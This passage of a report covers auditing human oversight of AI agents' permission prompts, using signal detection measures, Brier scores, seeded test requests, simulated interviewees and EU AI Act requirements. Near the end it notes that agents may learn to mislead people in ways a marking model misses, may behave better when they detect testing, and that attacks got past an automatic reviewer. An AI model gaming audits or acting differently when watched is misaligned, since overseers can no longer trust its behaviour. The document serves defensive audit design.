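Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer who can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, like the random reviewer in the example above, has a d′ of 0. The other reviewer's d′ is about 3.3. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards approving, and a lower c means the reviewer is more willing to refuse.

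Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this theory to people checking AI outputs for inaccuracy or unfairness. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments that used the theory to study how well people checked information extracted by an AI. Both the information people received beforehand and how the screen presented information during the task significantly affected how well they found errors.

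The same calculation can be applied to the approval screens that Hossain and colleagues tested, using their published counts.

| Interface | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Chronological log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

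People using the ledger were better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones, and they were also more inclined to refuse. Greater caution seems to explain more of the improvement. If switching from the conventional prompt to the ledger had changed only people's caution (c), they would have refused about 67% of unsafe requests and 21% of legitimate ones. If it had changed only their ability to tell the two apart (d′), they would have refused about 55% and 5%.

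Caution is only part of the explanation. If d′ had not improved, people who refused 75.8% of unsafe requests would also have refused about 29% of legitimate ones, twice the rate with the ledger.

The improvement in discrimination is also less certain than the change in caution. If all 240 decisions for each interface were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about −0.02 to 1.06 for the rise in d′ and about 0.30 to 0.84 for the fall in c. The real uncertainty is probably greater because each person made 12 decisions. The formulas also assume that impressions vary equally for safe and unsafe requests, and pooling the counts hides differences between people.

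An auditor needs harmless test requests as well as dangerous ones to calculate d′. Anthropic's tester study planted only a dangerous command, which testers refused 13.6% of the time. If they also refused 3% of harmless requests, their d′ was about 0.8. If they refused 13.6% of harmless requests too, their d′ was zero, meaning their refusals did not distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones.

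### Whether people know when they are wrong

After someone answers a test request, the auditor can ask them what the action would do and how confident they are in their decision. Comprehension questions should be about the action's effect, such as "Could you get these files back?", because people may repeat a command's name without knowing what it does. Someone who answers correctly but approved a forbidden action may have overlooked the restriction or not compared it with the action, so a clearer description of the action probably won't help them much.

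The Brier score compares people's confidence with how often they are right:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of decisions, pᵢ is the person's stated probability that decision i was right, and oᵢ is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A person who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if the decision was right and 0.81 if it was wrong. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, however many of their decisions are right.

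A low Brier score can mean that people know which of their decisions to doubt, or just that they make few mistakes. In the ledger study, people using the conventional prompt were right 68.3% of the time. Stating that figure as their confidence in every decision would have scored 0.216, and their actual score was only slightly better, at 0.210. People using the ledger were right 80.8% of the time. Stating 80.8% confidence in every decision would have scored 0.155, and their actual score was 0.143.

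Most of the difference between the two interfaces therefore came from people being right more often. Their confidence gave only slightly more information about which decisions were wrong. An agent that asks for a second opinion whenever a user seems unsure would still miss many wrong approvals, because they would come from users who seemed confident. An audit should report accuracy alongside the Brier score so that readers can make this comparison.

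Asking for a confidence rating after every real prompt would be tiresome, so it makes sense to collect ratings for only a sample of test requests.

### Whether answers respond to the stakes

Economists use a survey method called contingent valuation to estimate how much people value things that nobody sells, such as the survival of wild birds. A scope test checks the answers by changing the size of the benefit. If people care about how many birds survive, they should usually be willing to pay more to save more of them.

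In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to stop 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. People may have been expressing general support for protecting birds instead of valuing a particular number. But the survey described each number as a small share of all the birds, so some people may have seen little difference between them.

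An auditor could test an agent's prompts by asking one group to approve a $30 payment to an unfamiliar company and another group to approve a $3,000 payment to the same company. If both groups refuse equally often, the amount probably isn't affecting their decisions. Each person should see only one version, because someone who sees both can easily guess that the larger payment deserves more caution and may answer more carefully than in ordinary use.

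A person can fail a scope test without making a mistake. If every file in a folder is temporary, deleting 2,000 of them may be no worse than deleting 20, so the auditor should choose requests where the amount clearly matters. A comprehension question can then help separate people who overlooked the amount from people who noticed it and approved anyway.

### How many test requests to use

A company might want to know its users' catch rate to within three percentage points. The usual formula for the number of answers it needs is

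n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

where p is the expected catch rate, E is the margin of error, and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. If the company expects a rate of 14%, similar to that of Anthropic's testers, it needs

n = 3.84 × 0.14 × 0.86 / 0.03² ≈ 514

answers to seeded prompts. With 1,053 answers, Anthropic's own estimate had a margin of about two points. A margin of one point would take about 4,600 answers.

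Suppose the company has 100 users who each answer 50 prompts a day, and 1% of those prompts are dangerous test requests. It would collect 50 answers to these requests a day and reach 514 after about 11 working days. It would also need answers to harmless test requests to estimate the false refusal rate.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but answers from the same person usually resemble each other. If each person answers m seeded prompts and the correlation between their answers is ρ, the company should multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five prompts per person and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8, so the company would need about 925 answers from 185 people.

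A company that wants to compare two versions of a prompt, or the beginning and end of a session, needs enough answers from each. It should also decide what to compare before looking at the results, since some differences will be due to chance.

### Auditing the questions themselves

An auditor can also check an agent's questions without waiting for people's answers. The most relevant research is on AI interviewers, which ask people about their experiences and opinions. *InterviewPlayground* (October 2026) describes software that tests these interviewers on simulated people and measures, among other things, how many leading questions they ask.

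Each simulated person has a short description, 200 made-up memories, and low, medium or high levels of six traits, such as knowledge and willingness to share private information. When the interviewer asks a question, the software selects five relevant memories, with some random error to imitate forgetting, and a language model writes the reply. Another model then reads the interview in excerpts and marks the leading questions.

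To check whether the simulations predict results with real people, the researchers had five AI interviewers question 450 people about weight management, Asian American politics, or AI use at work. They then ran the same interviewers on simulated people and compared the results for each of the 15 combinations of interviewer and topic.

| Measure | Correlation between simulated and human interviews |
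|---|---|
| Leading questions | 0.98 |
| Unclear questions | 0.85 |
| People's overall rating of the experience | 0.67 |
| People's comfort | 0.60 |
| Average of all 12 measures | 0.86 |

For leading questions, the correlation between results for simulated and real people had a 95% confidence interval of 0.93 to 0.99 (1 would mean the two rose together in an exact straight line). Interviewers that asked simulated people many leading questions also asked real people many.

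The simulated people don't have to be very realistic. With a much smaller model as the simulator, the average correlation fell to 0.62, but the correlation for leading questions was still 0.93. How often an interviewer asks leading questions seems to depend mostly on the interviewer, so developers may be able to check for them with a cheap simulator before involving real people.

The model that marked the questions agreed with human experts about as well as they agreed with each other. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), its labels scored 0.70 against the median rating of three experts, and the experts scored 0.68 against each other. Scores at this level still leave room for disagreement about what counts as leading. The same model marked both sets of interviews, so any problems it consistently missed would go unmarked in both and wouldn't lower the correlation.

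All five interviewers used the same underlying model, and none of them asked permission for actions, so the result may not carry over to agents. The measure is still easy to adapt. The auditor could randomly sample an agent's questions and report how many per 100 are leading or unclear, because a raw count would make agents look worse just for asking more questions. People should check some of the labels, especially for fixed templates, where one wrong label could affect thousands of prompts.

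A model that reads only the conversation can flag "Which of these unused accounts should I close first?", but it can't detect that the agent found no backup and failed to mention it. To find omissions, the auditor has to compare each question with the facts the agent had when it asked. This can also reveal unnecessary questions, such as a request for a date the user already gave. In the interviews, repetition was the most common cause of a bad experience. One participant complained that the interviewer had asked the same thing six times.

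### How an audit can mislead

Consistency is necessary for a valid answer but doesn't guarantee one, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. A user who clicks "Yes" to everything will get a perfect score for stability and pass any wording test in which "Yes" always means approval. An audit of permission prompts that leaves out seeded prompts could therefore give its best scores to the least careful users.

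Seeded prompts can also change the behaviour they measure. Users who expect tests may read more carefully, so the measured catch rate may be higher than the rate in workplaces that don't run tests. The extra care can be a benefit if the tests continue. Airport security similarly inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags to train and test screeners.

The more serious danger is that a user will mistake a real threat for a test and approve it, expecting nothing to happen. A user who finds a fake command to wipe their disk may also stop trusting the agent. Companies can reduce these problems by telling users in advance that tests will occur and that they should treat every request as real, and by identifying each test immediately after the user answers. The software also has to guarantee that approving a test does nothing, as it did in Anthropic's study.

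Simulated people are useful for finding leading questions but less reliable for predicting how real people will react. In *InterviewPlayground*, simulated people who didn't want to discuss a sensitive subject usually said so, so the interviewer moved on. Real people more often said nothing at the time and reported their discomfort afterwards. An agent tested only on simulated people might therefore seem better at respecting people's limits than it is. Simulated people would probably also be a poor guide to fatigue unless someone built it into them, and then the result would depend on the builder's assumptions.

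Developers can tune an agent to pass the audit. If they reward it for questions that the marking model doesn't flag, it may learn to mislead people in ways that the marking model doesn't recognise. The agent may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested, so auditors should include questions the agent asked in ordinary use.

One remedy is to keep some tests secret. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had got past Anthropic's automatic reviewer but kept a separate set secret. After Anthropic made changes, the reviewer caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The improvement therefore extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had seen. An auditor could likewise keep seeded prompts and equivalent wordings secret, and replace them regularly.

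### Who could run an audit

An agent's developer can most easily vary the wording and order of its prompts. A business that uses the agent knows more about which actions would be harmful in its own work. An outside auditor has less reason to hide poor results and can keep tests secret from the developer, but depends on the other two for access. A good audit would probably involve all three, with the auditor choosing the secret tests and publishing the results.

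Whoever runs the audit needs a log that records:

- the exact text and layout of each prompt, including the order of the options and any default;
- the exact tool call, and the facts the agent had when it asked;
- the answer, how long the person took, and how many prompts they had already answered;
- what the agent did next, and whether anyone later reversed it;
- the version of the agent and prompt template, and whether the request was a test.

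Ordinary software, not the agent, should write this log. The log will often contain private messages, file names and details of how quickly employees work. Removing these protects people but can make it impossible to check whether a prompt left out an important fact. An auditor could instead inspect a small sample on the company's own computers and take away only the scores. Employers should also avoid punishing employees for their individual scores, since those who fear punishment may refuse everything.

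The cost of an audit depends on how much detail the auditor wants. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating some items adds 5–10% to the cost of annotation, and that testing different wordings as well raises this to 15–25%. A full study adds at least 50%, because it repeats 20–30% of items after a week or two, compares different groups of people, and includes interviews with 10 to 20 annotators. A company could reserve full studies for agents that can cause serious harm, and repeat a smaller audit whenever it changes the model or the prompts.

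### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that these people should be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of their tendency to trust it too much, override its outputs and stop it. Article 14 mentions suitable interface tools, which could include approval screens. It doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require seeded prompts, repeated questions or any other test described here.

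Article 9 of the Act requires testing to ensure that high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements for them. These include human oversight, so a regulator could argue that companies have to test whether that oversight works. But the article doesn't specify how to test it, and a company could argue that checking the stop button is enough.

These duties apply to systems used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. An agent that sorts someone's email or edits a program usually won't count as high-risk, even if it can delete important files. The duties don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a recent amendment delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the eight categories of high-risk use listed in the Act, but left the oversight requirements unchanged. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025),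 a timeline last updated in October 2026, the whole Act will take full effect in 2028.

Technical standards could make the requirements more specific. European and international standards bodies were still developing them when Langer and colleagues wrote their paper, and the researchers expected compliance tests to fall somewhere between a checklist and an experiment. A checklist might cover whether a system has a stop button and whether its overseers have had training. It takes few resources, but a company could tick every box while its employees approved most of the dangerous requests they saw. An experiment would measure whether people catch errors and intervene, but it takes time and expertise that small companies may not have, and its results may not apply to a different workplace.

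Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant. EDPS (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, comes closer to the aim of an audit by defining effective oversight as human involvement that has a real, positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. To show that its permission prompts met this definition, a company would need evidence of the problems people caught, not just a record that somebody had clicked "Yes".
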